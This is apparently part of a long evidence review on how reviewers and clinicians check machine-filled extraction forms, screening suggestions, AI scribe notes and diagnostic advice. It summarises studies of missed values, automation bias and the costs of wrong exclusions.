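Simmons and colleagues used software that gave Llama only the chunks of each article that seemed relevant to the question. That may explain why the model so often answered from the wrong passage instead of giving no answer.

Strict scoring explains part of the last row. Sulaimanov and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so all four models scored 0% on each study's main result, although the models had found it in 89% to 98% of articles. This raises the number of wrong values and so lowers the share of errors that are missing items. The raw counts of false "not reported" answers are more informative. Out of 2,002 fields, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 26 such answers, Sonar Pro 80, Gemini 3 Pro 92 and GPT-5.2 101, or 1% to 5%.

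Sulaimanov and colleagues think Claude left few values missing because it nearly always gave an answer, even when uncertain. They don't consider either guessing or leaving a blank better in itself. But if a team's checkers do open the articles, a model that guesses may be safer, because a wrong guess appears on the form and they can check it against the article. This is a reason to be wary of tools that withhold uncertain values, as Covidence says its tool does.

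Newer models have improved on the worst of these figures and on the results in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), where the 2024 version of Elicit gave incomplete answers for 46% of items and wrong ones for 4%. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 82% of 384 fields completely right. Most of their errors were missing details, such as a mean without its range.

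Models still miss many items when they aren't told how many to look for. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, gave six freely downloadable models 90 articles on growing two crops together. An article could contain any number of comparisons, each needing its own row. The best average score was 0.577 out of 1, on a measure that penalises wrong, invented and missing entries. When the researchers repeated the original meta-analysis with the models' data, they usually got the direction of the effect right but not its size.

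In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), research agents built on stronger models had a similar weakness when they had to find papers on a heart-muscle protein and extract measurements from them. The agents using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no citations, and the measurements they reported under the right conditions were usually close to the true values. But even the best agent, which used Opus 4.8, missed about half of the papers on the experts' list, and its recall ranged from 37% to 74% over five runs. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well miss less.

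People leave things out as well. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, 67 of GPT-5's long answers lacked something the experts had included, and 62 contained a point that the source paper supported but the experts had left out.

### The illusion of exploratory breadth

A checker may also believe she has considered everything a study reported when she has considered only what the machine showed her. Messeri and Crockett (2024) call this the illusion of exploratory breadth, and Macnamara applies the idea to meta-analysis. Macnamara writes that a careful reviewer reads the supplement as well as the article, follows links to registrations and data, and compares other versions of the text, such as a preprint or dissertation. A model given only the article's PDF has done none of this, but the form it fills in looks just as complete.

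Unlike complacency, the illusion can affect a diligent checker. The checker in the example compared every value with the article and had good reason to feel thorough.

Some tools read only part of the article. Sulaimanov and colleagues gave their models plain text without the figures, so "not reported" could only mean that the item was not in that text. In the Japanese trial of o3, the software read only the beginning of each paper. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, point out that the abstract alone could have supplied every field on that form, and that the form had no field for an effect estimate or a denominator.

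Macnamara proposes measuring the illusion, but nobody seems to have measured it in meta-analysts. One way would be to give reviewers a form filled in from the article alone, ask what share of the study's outcomes they think it covers, and check their answers against the supplement and registration.

Interviews with clinicians suggest that people may worry about the wrong kind of error. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) report that all eight clinicians interviewed so far in an ongoing study raised the problem of invented information, but none had thought seriously about missing information until the interviewer brought it up. Roberts and colleagues argue that a link to the source lets a user check an invented claim, but that only reading the full record will reliably reveal missing information.

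### Checks aimed at what is absent

To catch missing values, a checker could list every outcome the review needs from a study before opening the form. She would draw the list from the study's methods, results, supplement and trial registration, then look for each outcome in the form. If fainting were on her list but had no row in the form, for example, she would see that it was missing. No published experiment seems to have tested this method with reviewers.

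The closest test used language models as the checkers. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took notes of medical consultations and removed, added or altered one fact in each. They asked a model to score the flawed and intact versions against the transcript. Across eight ways of asking, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

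The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. Using separate steps, it flagged 25% of the notes with a missing fact and 3% of the intact ones. With a single prompt and more room to reason, it flagged 37% and 6%. The best of the original scoring methods had flagged 8% and 6.5%. Even with the improvement, most notes with a missing fact were not flagged. About a third of the improvement came from having a list and the rest from asking a yes-or-no question about each fact, which suggests that a reviewer should check outcomes one at a time.

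Listing may help people less than it helped the model. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught missing information about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Another option is to give the form fixed rows for expected items, such as known side effects. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were much better at noticing removed text when a placeholder marked the gap, and a row labelled "fainting" might similarly help a person notice a missing value. Fixed rows won't help with a side effect that nobody expected, because they have to be on the form in advance.

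Naming the outcomes in the prompt has better support, though it prevents missing items instead of detecting them. In tests by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, it raised recall by an average of 15 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's statistical results, recall rose from 44.5% to 76%, more than perfect checking of the original entries could have achieved. Merging three models' answers added 6 points, and asking a model to review its own work added 2.

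A second model can expose a missing item only if it finds what the first one missed. Vivekanantha and colleagues say that at least one of their two models was completely right in 95% of fields, but the counts in their table add up to 88%. Both models were incomplete in 28 fields, and the agreement figures imply that the models gave the same incomplete answer in about 27 of these, so comparing their answers would have flagged almost none of them. A person who fills in a blank form independently has a better chance of exposing a missing item because she reads the article herself, and any value she enters where the machine left a blank counts as a disagreement.

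A team can also estimate how many of its blanks are false. If the machine answered "not reported" 300 times, someone can pick 60 of those answers at random and search the full report and supplements for each. Finding 6 false ones would suggest a rate of about 10%, or 30 in all, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. This won't reveal outcomes that have no row. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the articles in full without the machine's form.

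## Include and exclude suggestions during screening

If a reviewer accepts a machine's wrong "exclude" suggestion, the review loses a whole study, whereas an outcome the machine misses during extraction loses it one row of a study's data. Reviewers also wrongly exclude studies without a machine, so the main question is whether suggestions make them do so more or less often.

### How often people err without a machine

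Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, counted the errors of 85 reviewers in 25 reviews at an American centre. Two people independently voted on each of 139,467 records, and a record went on to full-text review if either voted to include it. A vote counted as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies. By that standard, 10.76% of votes were wrong, and averages by clinical area ranged from about 6% to 21%.

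That figure combines false inclusions with false exclusions. Wang and colleagues don't report them separately, but their other results put limits on each. Only 5.48% of records ended up in the reviews, and each of those had at most one vote to exclude it, since two would have removed it. False exclusions therefore account for at most about 2.7% of all votes, and false inclusions for at least 8%, or three quarters of the errors. (The limits are approximate because they combine averages across reviews.) Many of the false inclusions were hardly mistakes, because it is reasonable to read the full article when the abstract gives too little information. The figure also omits the worst errors, the relevant records that both people excluded, because nobody looked at those again.

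Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool with an error rate similar to a human's may be good enough to replace one of the two reviewers. But a tool that excluded every record would have missed every relevant one and still been wrong on only 5.48% of records, half the human error rate.

In the randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020), 280 people on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform screened abstracts on a drug topic or a public health topic. The researchers used two published reviews as the reference standard. One screener missed 13.4% of the relevant records and let through 20.8% of the irrelevant ones, while two screeners missed 2.5% and let through 31.3%.

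Professionals are not clearly better. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three older studies in which individual screeners, ranging from students to experienced reviewers, caught 47% to 90% of relevant records. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues, 2019), single reviewers from five professional teams missed an average of 22% of the relevant trials of depression treatments.

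### The Utrecht experiments

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint from Utrecht University, reports preregistered experiments on whether AI input changes people's screening decisions. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned them to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Each person also saw some abstracts under the name of a prestigious journal, some under a less prestigious one and some with no journal named.

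The AI's opinion biased decisions in all three groups. The preprint's abstract describes it as a "strong and consistent authority cue" but doesn't quantify the effect. Separate figures for relevant and irrelevant abstracts would matter more than an average, because a recommendation that leads people to include more abstracts helps them when those abstracts are relevant and misleads them when they aren't.

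As the design is described, the AI's opinion depended on the participant's group and not on whether the abstract was relevant. If so, it contained no information about relevance and could only make people more or less willing to include a record. Participants presumably didn't know this, so the experiments are better evidence that suggestions sway people than that people are bad at deciding when to follow them. A real screening tool suggests including some records and excluding others, and a reviewer can get some sense of its accuracy over a few hundred abstracts. The professionals were also not necessarily experienced reviewers.

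Journal names had much less influence. Their main effect was to make people more likely to include an irrelevant abstract when it appeared under a prestigious name.

An earlier study, *Risk factors for abstracts falsely excluded during single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2023), analysed 1,000 decisions about 80 relevant records from the crowd trial. Records from journals with a low citation-based rank were more likely to be wrongly excluded, as were cross-sectional studies and some other studies without randomisation. The link with journal rank may have more to do with what lower-ranked journals publish, or how clearly their abstracts are written, than with screeners looking down on obscure journals, because when the Utrecht researchers varied the label themselves, it mainly harmed decisions about irrelevant abstracts. The screeners' experience and self-rated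 expertise were among the least useful predictors of a wrong exclusion.

### Why a wrong exclusion costs more

If a record is wrongly included, somebody reads the full article later and throws it out. According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane accepts a single person for screening titles and abstracts if two aren't feasible, but considers it essential that two people judge the full texts independently. An exclusion based on the title and abstract, which nobody revisits, can therefore be one person's decision.

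In *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini, 2026), one person screened 11,872 titles and abstracts and kept 694, of which 591 proved ineligible when the full texts were read. There is no comparable figure for how many of the 11,178 records excluded at the first step were excluded wrongly. A later check of reference lists found nine more eligible articles. Such checks can recover wrongly excluded studies, but the original search may never have found these nine.

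Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, put the typical inclusion rate at 1% to 5%. In their test, only 34 of 8,277 records were relevant. Their small model found 31 of these but also included about 1,120 irrelevant records. They considered wrongly including records better than missing relevant ones, because a person can remove the extra records later but won't see the three relevant ones the model excluded.

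Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. The first two rows below use the rates from the crowd trial. The others assume a hypothetical machine that wrongly excludes 5% of relevant records and wrongly includes 10% of irrelevant ones.

| Who screens | Relevant records lost | Irrelevant records sent to full text |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 13 | 1,019 |
| Two people | 2 or 3 | 1,534 |
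| The machine alone | 5 | 490 |
| A person checking the machine's suggestions | 3 | 294 |
| A person and the machine separately, either can include | fewer than 1 | 1,407 |

The fourth row assumes that the checker catches 40% of both kinds of error and overturns none of the machine's correct suggestions. Even this rather weak check does better than one person working alone, because the machine is better than she is. The last row assumes that the person and the machine make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if a vague abstract confuses both.

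Two reviewers would need about 69 hours between them to remove the 294 irrelevant records that the checker lets through, based on an estimate cited by Wang and colleagues of 7 minutes per reviewer to screen a full text. Full-text screening will not recover the three relevant records that were wrongly excluded.

Given these time estimates, a checker may also look in the wrong place. The machine has marked 585 records "include" and 4,415 "exclude". She can read the 585 abstracts in about nine hours, and each wrong inclusion she removes saves her team 14 minutes later. Reading the 4,415 would take 66 hours, and only five of them (one in 883) are relevant. Anyone trying to save time will concentrate on the inclusions, and even someone who reads the exclusions conscientiously is more likely to miss a relevant record because there are so few.

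Keeping every record that either the person or the machine marks for inclusion would miss about two fewer studies than checking suggestions does, but would add about 260 hours of full-text reading. A team that can't spare those hours could have someone settle the disagreements from the abstracts, but then the result depends on how that person treats the machine's suggestions.

### Settling disagreements with a machine

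The study of DistillerAI, a screening tool from before the era of large language models, tested this arrangement. Each professional team trained the tool on 300 abstracts, and one reviewer then screened the other 2,172 without seeing the tool's predictions. The reviewer and the tool disagreed on about 8% of records. A second reviewer settled these conflicts and usually sided with the first reviewer.

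Siding with the human reviewer was sensible, because DistillerAI found only 20 of the 144 relevant trials, counting each team's trials separately. The single reviewers missed 32 and the whole procedure missed 31, so adding the tool's vote and an adjudicator recovered one trial on balance. The tool also voted to exclude at least 92 relevant trials that the reviewers had included, but the final totals suggest that the adjudicators kept nearly all of them.

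Gartlehner and colleagues don't say whether the adjudicators knew which vote was the machine's, and no published study seems to have compared adjudicators who knew with adjudicators who didn't. A team could run the comparison itself by hiding the source of the votes on a random half of its conflicts. The effect of knowing the source may have changed since 2019. If the machine is good, an adjudicator who always sides with the human loses every study the human missed. In the example above, that is 13 studies, about 12 of which the machine had found. An adjudicator who trusts the machine too much would make the opposite mistake and discard the few relevant records that only the human had noticed.

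A machine's suggestion can also prompt people to recheck their own exclusions. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends this after language models flagged some relevant studies that human screeners had wrongly excluded. The recommendation makes sense, but the paper says its effect still needs a quantitative study.

Some teams now screen with two models. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model to screen the abstracts independently, and people judged the disagreements. Human screeners removed 223 of the 1,707 records labelled "include", or 13%. Under this procedure, a relevant record that both models excluded might never reach a person. The paper warns that two models can agree closely with each other but much less with people.

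### A place in the list, or a probability

Ranking is a less explicit kind of suggestion and probably the most common. Abogunrin and colleagues found 134 uses of AI in 111 health reviews. Of these, 88 were in title and abstract screening, mainly to put the records most likely to be relevant first. The software typically reorders the list as it learns from the reviewer's decisions. Some of the review teams raised the concern that a record's rank could influence the decision about it, but the evidence for this comes from other sources.

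Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, measured how the order in which people see web pages affects their judgements of relevance to a search topic. They collected eight judgements on each of 32,375 topic-page pairs, four from people who saw the pages in order of likely relevance and four from people who saw them in random order. The ranked order made people favour pages that many search engines had placed near the top. It did not substantially change the time they spent on each page and made no practical difference to how well they agreed with one another, so a team that monitored only speed and agreement would have missed the effect.

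Smaller experiments have found that order can have the opposite effect. Sakai and colleagues describe one from 1988 in which people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. When the best came first, people underrated them, apparently saving the top scores for something better. Screeners choose between including and excluding, so they have less reason to hold back. Nobody seems to have repeated the large comparison with abstracts and real eligibility criteria, and the size of the effect in a review is unknown.

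Even a small influence could matter when a team stops screening before the end of the list. One common rule is to stop after a set number of exclusions in a row, for example ten in a rapid review (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026, *AISysRev*). If one in twenty of the records at that point is relevant, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the next ten will all be irrelevant and the reviewer will stop with relevant records still ahead of her. If she also excludes a relevant record because it sits among the unlikely ones, that exclusion counts towards the ten. In software that learns from her decisions, it may also push similar records further down the list. Abogunrin and colleagues report that the field has no validated stopping rule.

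AISysRev is a screening tool, and its designers describe its language models as "providing suggestions only". Reviewers can screen without the models, or they can see each model's suggestion beside the abstract as a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7, and a probability of inclusion. Another view sorts the list by average probability. Huotala and colleagues hope that the ratings and probabilities will reveal uncertainty and show which records need human review.

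They may do so, but a reviewer could easily misread a probability of 0.15 as a no. If the numbers are well calibrated, 15 of every 100 records marked 0.15 are relevant. In a search where 2% of records are relevant, such a record is more than seven times as likely to be relevant as an average one, and most teams would want to see the article. No study seems to have tested whether a displayed probability sways screeners more or less than a plain "exclude", and Huotala and colleagues have yet to compare people screening with and without their tool.

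Two experts did try it on 137 papers for an update of their review of time pressure in software engineering. The three models, all since superseded, did well on the 107 clear exclusions and 6 clear inclusions, and made their mistakes on the other 24 papers. For instance, they often excluded a paper on hackathons because its abstract mentioned time pressure only in passing, though the experts wanted to read it in full. Seven of the 13 papers the experts kept were borderline in this way. A reviewer is likely to be unsure about such papers herself, and so most open to a suggestion. Calling the model's output a suggestion leaves the decision with her, but that may not prevent automation bias, since the Utrecht participants also had the final say.

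### Deciding who may exclude

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose rules for what an AI may do at each step of a review. They drew the rules from existing standards and research, then revised them after consulting 21 researchers and information specialists. For screening there are three tiers:

| Tier | What the AI may do | Who decides on exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Rank or label records | A person, who screens first |
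| Moderate trust | Recommend exclusions | A person, who checks every one until the AI passes a pilot test |
| High consequence, such as reviews for guidelines | Act as second reviewer, prefilter or ranking aid | People, unless the team has validated the AI in that field and justifies relying on it |

The team sets the AI's tier based on a pilot that compares the AI's output with human decisions on obvious exclusions, borderline records and "sentinel" studies that the review must include. The team repeats the pilot if it changes the model, the prompt or the criteria, or if the AI starts missing sentinel studies. At full-text screening, people always make the final decision by consensus and disregard any AI judgement that doesn't cite a passage in the article.

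The emphasis on exclusions fits the consequences of each kind of error, but some of the boundaries are vague. A prefilter removes records before anyone reads them, which is hard to distinguish from excluding them. The low tier lets the AI label records for a person who screens first, but it is unclear whether she sees the labels while screening. If she does, her judgment doesn't really come before the AI's.

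Most teams also have too few relevant records for a pilot to show with confidence that the AI is sensitive enough. If the AI misses none of *n* relevant records, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To be confident of 95% sensitivity, a team would need 60 relevant records without a miss. If 2% of records are relevant, it would have to screen about 3,000 at random to find that many. Sentinel studies can make up the shortfall, but well-known studies are probably easier to recognise than obscure ones.

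The denominator of a false-exclusion rate also matters. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a policy review in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, with an estimated false-exclusion rate of zero and an upper confidence limit of 5%. The risk is modest if that limit is a share of the relevant articles, but if it is a share of the excluded articles, it allows for about 2,100 wrongly excluded articles, more than the 1,738 that GPT-4 kept.

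Like Cochrane's position statement, the pilot tests the machine but not the person who confirms its exclusions. ARISMA's only measure of the reviewers is the override rate. The team must test the AI again if reviewers start overruling it more often, but a drop in overrides triggers no action, even though it could mean that reviewers have stopped reading the abstracts.

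## Clinicians checking machine-written records and suggestions

Doctors routinely approve machine-written text, so hospitals have far more records of people accepting and overriding a machine's output than any review team has. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor reads the draft, changes what she thinks is wrong, and signs it. Other software drafts replies to patients' messages or suggests a diagnosis. Long before language models, doctors were already copying a patient's previous note forward and editing it, and approving billing codes that software proposed.

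A doctor checking a machine-written record is the closest working parallel to a reviewer checking a pre-filled extraction form. In both cases, a busy professional takes responsibility for a draft that is mostly right, and usually nobody checks it afterwards. But the doctor was at the consultation and remembers some of it, whereas the reviewer may never have read the article.

### Notes drafted from a consultation

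At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months of 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked the doctors to check a sample of the drafts for four kinds of problem and rate how much harm each problem could do if nobody corrected it. In the table, "serious" means a rating of 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

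| Problem in the draft | Share of 356 drafts | Share with a serious case |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Something invented | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something from the visit wrongly included or misattributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About a third of the drafts had at least one problem, and 5.3% had a serious one. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, an error similar to attaching a number to the wrong group in an extraction form.

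The scribe's vendor separately measured how much the doctors edited 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and doctors signed 143 notes (14.9%) without any edits. These figures don't show what share of errors the doctors caught, because 68% of the rated drafts had no problem, so doctors who checked perfectly could have left far more than 15% of notes unedited. But if serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rated drafts, about 8 of the 143 went into patients' records with a serious error.

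The amount of editing is also a poor guide to the number of errors. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, compared with 8% in family practice, although at least three quarters of the drafts they rated had no problem. They may have wanted their notes written differently. The samples are small, with 26 notes rated and 21 measured for editing. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes for signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. That would be easy, but the share would also rise if the scribe improved.

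The error rates may be too low, because the doctors whose checking is in question rated the drafts themselves. They relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and anything they overlooked counted as correct. In an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% of the sentences in machine-written notes were invented. If invented sentences occur independently, about 31% of 25-sentence notes would contain at least one, compared with the 11.5% that the Davis doctors reported. The software or the definitions could explain the difference, but doctors could also be missing many invented sentences in their own notes.

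In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted the edits into 713 units. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, while only 7% involved style. An edit could count in several categories. In one example, "Keppra one pump" twice a day became "Keppra 500 mg". Clinicians also deleted symptoms that seemed to be left over from earlier records.

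Clinicians read drafts closely enough to change clinical facts, but Guo and colleagues sampled only edited notes, which leaves out clinicians who sign without reading. Many edits also added detail to a statement that was already true, as when "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy". Counting every edit as a caught error would therefore overestimate both the machine's error rate and the checker's skill.

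Some errors are easy to spot. A cardiology clinic reports in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that its AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Another error read like ordinary medical advice. After a patient described having had cancer, the draft advised continuing chemotherapy, which was not the cardiologist's decision to make.

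Checkers can also miss an error when they compare the note with the recording. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of 142 test consultations that Fox, Markham and colleagues ran through three commercial scribes. The clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied. A checker who searched the transcript for "splint" would find it and might approve the note. The clinician would probably remember the brace if she checked the note that afternoon.

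The best result for human checking comes from speech recognition, which turns dictation into text without summarising it. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, perhaps because misheard words often make a sentence nonsensical. The paper warns that a fluent note may get less scrutiny than a rough one. Some errors do get through in practice. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found wrong drug names and diagnoses in notes that someone had presumably approved.

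### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors can ignore a software-drafted reply to a patient's message and write their own, and most do. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, summarise three hospital pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, use rose to 36% at follow-up, after nurses had joined. Staff in that pilot used only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing, or between 7% and 15% of the drafts they used, depending on which months the 2.6% covers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that nearly all drafts needed editing in live use.

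These low acceptance rates partly reflect how easy it is to discard a draft, so they are weaker evidence of careful checking than they seem. A reply may be only a few sentences long, so a doctor who dislikes the draft can quickly write another. A reviewer who distrusts a form with 70 filled fields would have much more work to redo.

Checking also takes time. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from a study of 146,000 conversations, that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would writing the reply. If that is common, a hurried doctor can save time by ignoring the draft or sending it as it stands instead of checking it properly.

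Doctors who edit a draft can still be influenced by it. In an experiment with six cancer specialists and 100 invented messages, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The doctors' replies were longer and more alike when they used the drafts than when they wrote alone. The drafts contained more educational material and fewer direct instructions than the doctors' own replies, so the similarity may mean that doctors left out advice they would otherwise have given. It could equally mean that the drafts reminded them of things they tend to forget.

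None of this measures the share of wrong drafts that doctors catch. That requires drafts with known errors, such as those Biro and colleagues gave to primary care doctors in a 2025 simulation. In live use, a doctor may discard a draft because it is wrong, because she prefers to phone, or because the patient doesn't need an answer, and the log records all three the same way.

### Wrong suggestions about a diagnosis

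Experiments on diagnosis do control when the machine is wrong. For the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists saw some wrong suggestions, *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share rated correctly at each level of experience:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
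| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the beginners, so their extra practice gave little protection. The last column shows how often radiologists chose the correct category, and the share who noticed that something was wrong must be at least that high. The rating scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong one.

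The gap between the columns also combines the gain from correct suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software would want to know the size of each. But everyone saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly without help, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated 75% correctly, the gain was 5 points and the loss 55.

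*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with the same limitation. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

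According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors scored 84.9% with the unaltered suggestions and 14 points lower with the flawed ones. For the top diagnosis, the difference was 18 points. Both groups had AI, although the newsletter presents this as a comparison of AI with no AI. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. Consulting the advice was optional, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice could be larger still. The trial had no untrained group, so the doctors might have done worse without the course.

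People may be misled as easily by a colleague as by a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If this holds generally, the trials in which reviewers checked each other's extraction forms are better evidence about checking a machine than they might seem.

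Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors with access should have scored close to 92% if they had obtained the same answers as the researchers and accepted them. But they had to decide what to ask, so they may never have obtained those answers, and they already had their own ideas by the time they asked. People checking a pre-filled form see its values without having to ask, so the mammogram experiment is probably the better guide to those forms.

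### Answers recorded before and after the suggestion

Recording people's answers before they see the suggestion makes it possible to separate help from harm. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each person received three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged whether each image showed a fracture or other abnormality, then judged it again with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. At the end they saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination, with its percentage confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was deliberately a poor one, right on 12 of the 21 examinations. (The averages in the paper fit 13.)

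| Group | AI right: before | AI right: after | AI wrong: before | AI wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

The AI's correct verdicts raised the radiographers' accuracy by 14.7 points, and its wrong ones lowered it by 4.3. Their final accuracy was still almost the same whether the AI was right (about 65%) or wrong (64%), because the AI happened to fail on examinations that they found easier, as their first answers show. Wrong verdicts lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points. Students also said more often that the verdict had changed their mind, 33% of the time compared with 19% for the radiographers.

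The measurement could make the AI look better than it was, because the first answers concerned single images and the last ones the whole examination. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so someone who correctly saw nothing on the other image would be marked wrong at first, and her accuracy would rise at the last step even without an AI. Rainey and colleagues did ask for a judgement of the whole examination before revealing the verdict, but left those answers out of their analysis. Using those whole-examination answers as the baseline would solve the problem.

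The estimate of harm is also uncertain, because it rests on 92 final answers and only the improvement when verdicts were correct was statistically significant. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may be why their unaided accuracy was close to chance.

A team that has measured both effects can work out how accurate a machine has to be. If right suggestions raise accuracy by *g* points and wrong ones lower it by *h*, the suggestions help overall as long as the machine's error rate is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). The limit for the students is 58%. Almost any machine would meet it, because people who are guessing have a lot to gain. A reviewer who gets 95% of fields right unaided can gain at most 5 points. If a wrong value lowers her accuracy by 40 points, the machine must be wrong on fewer than one field in nine (5/45).

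Other experiments with an unaided baseline also found that incorrect advice did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio), while incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten people who read breast-screening images for the NHS examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error, but these readers were professionals doing a version of their own job. Of the clinical results, this one should worry users of pre-filled forms most, because an unmarked cancer is like an outcome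 that has no row in the form. However, the study was small, and the AI was wrong more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

### Memory, time and the source document

A doctor who signs a note within a few hours compares it with her own memory of the consultation. Her check is a little like independent dual extraction, except that the second record is an unwritten memory that fades. This memory helps most with spotting missing information. The Davis doctors reported omissions more often than any other problem (though the survey asked about them directly), and the clinicians at Irvine made more insertions than deletions. A reviewer who hasn't read the article has no such memory, so she will probably notice fewer omissions than a doctor, even if she is equally careful.

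A reviewer checking a machine-filled extraction form can consult the article as often as she likes, and so can anyone who audits her work. A doctor checking a machine-written note may have nothing to check it against, because once the hospital deletes the recording, nobody can establish exactly what the patient said. When the article states a value plainly, such as a sample size, the reviewer should be able to catch nearly every error if she looks. Her misses on those fields are therefore better evidence of inattention than a doctor's misses are.

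Reviewers also have more time. Clinicians in the simulations described in *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, whereas reviewers in Gartlehner's trial spent a median of 84 minutes per study with Claude's help, so lack of time should explain fewer of their mistakes. But reviewers may spend weeks comparing similar forms with similar articles, while a doctor moves on to a new patient every few minutes, and the experiments on attention suggest that people stop looking closely during long, repetitive work.

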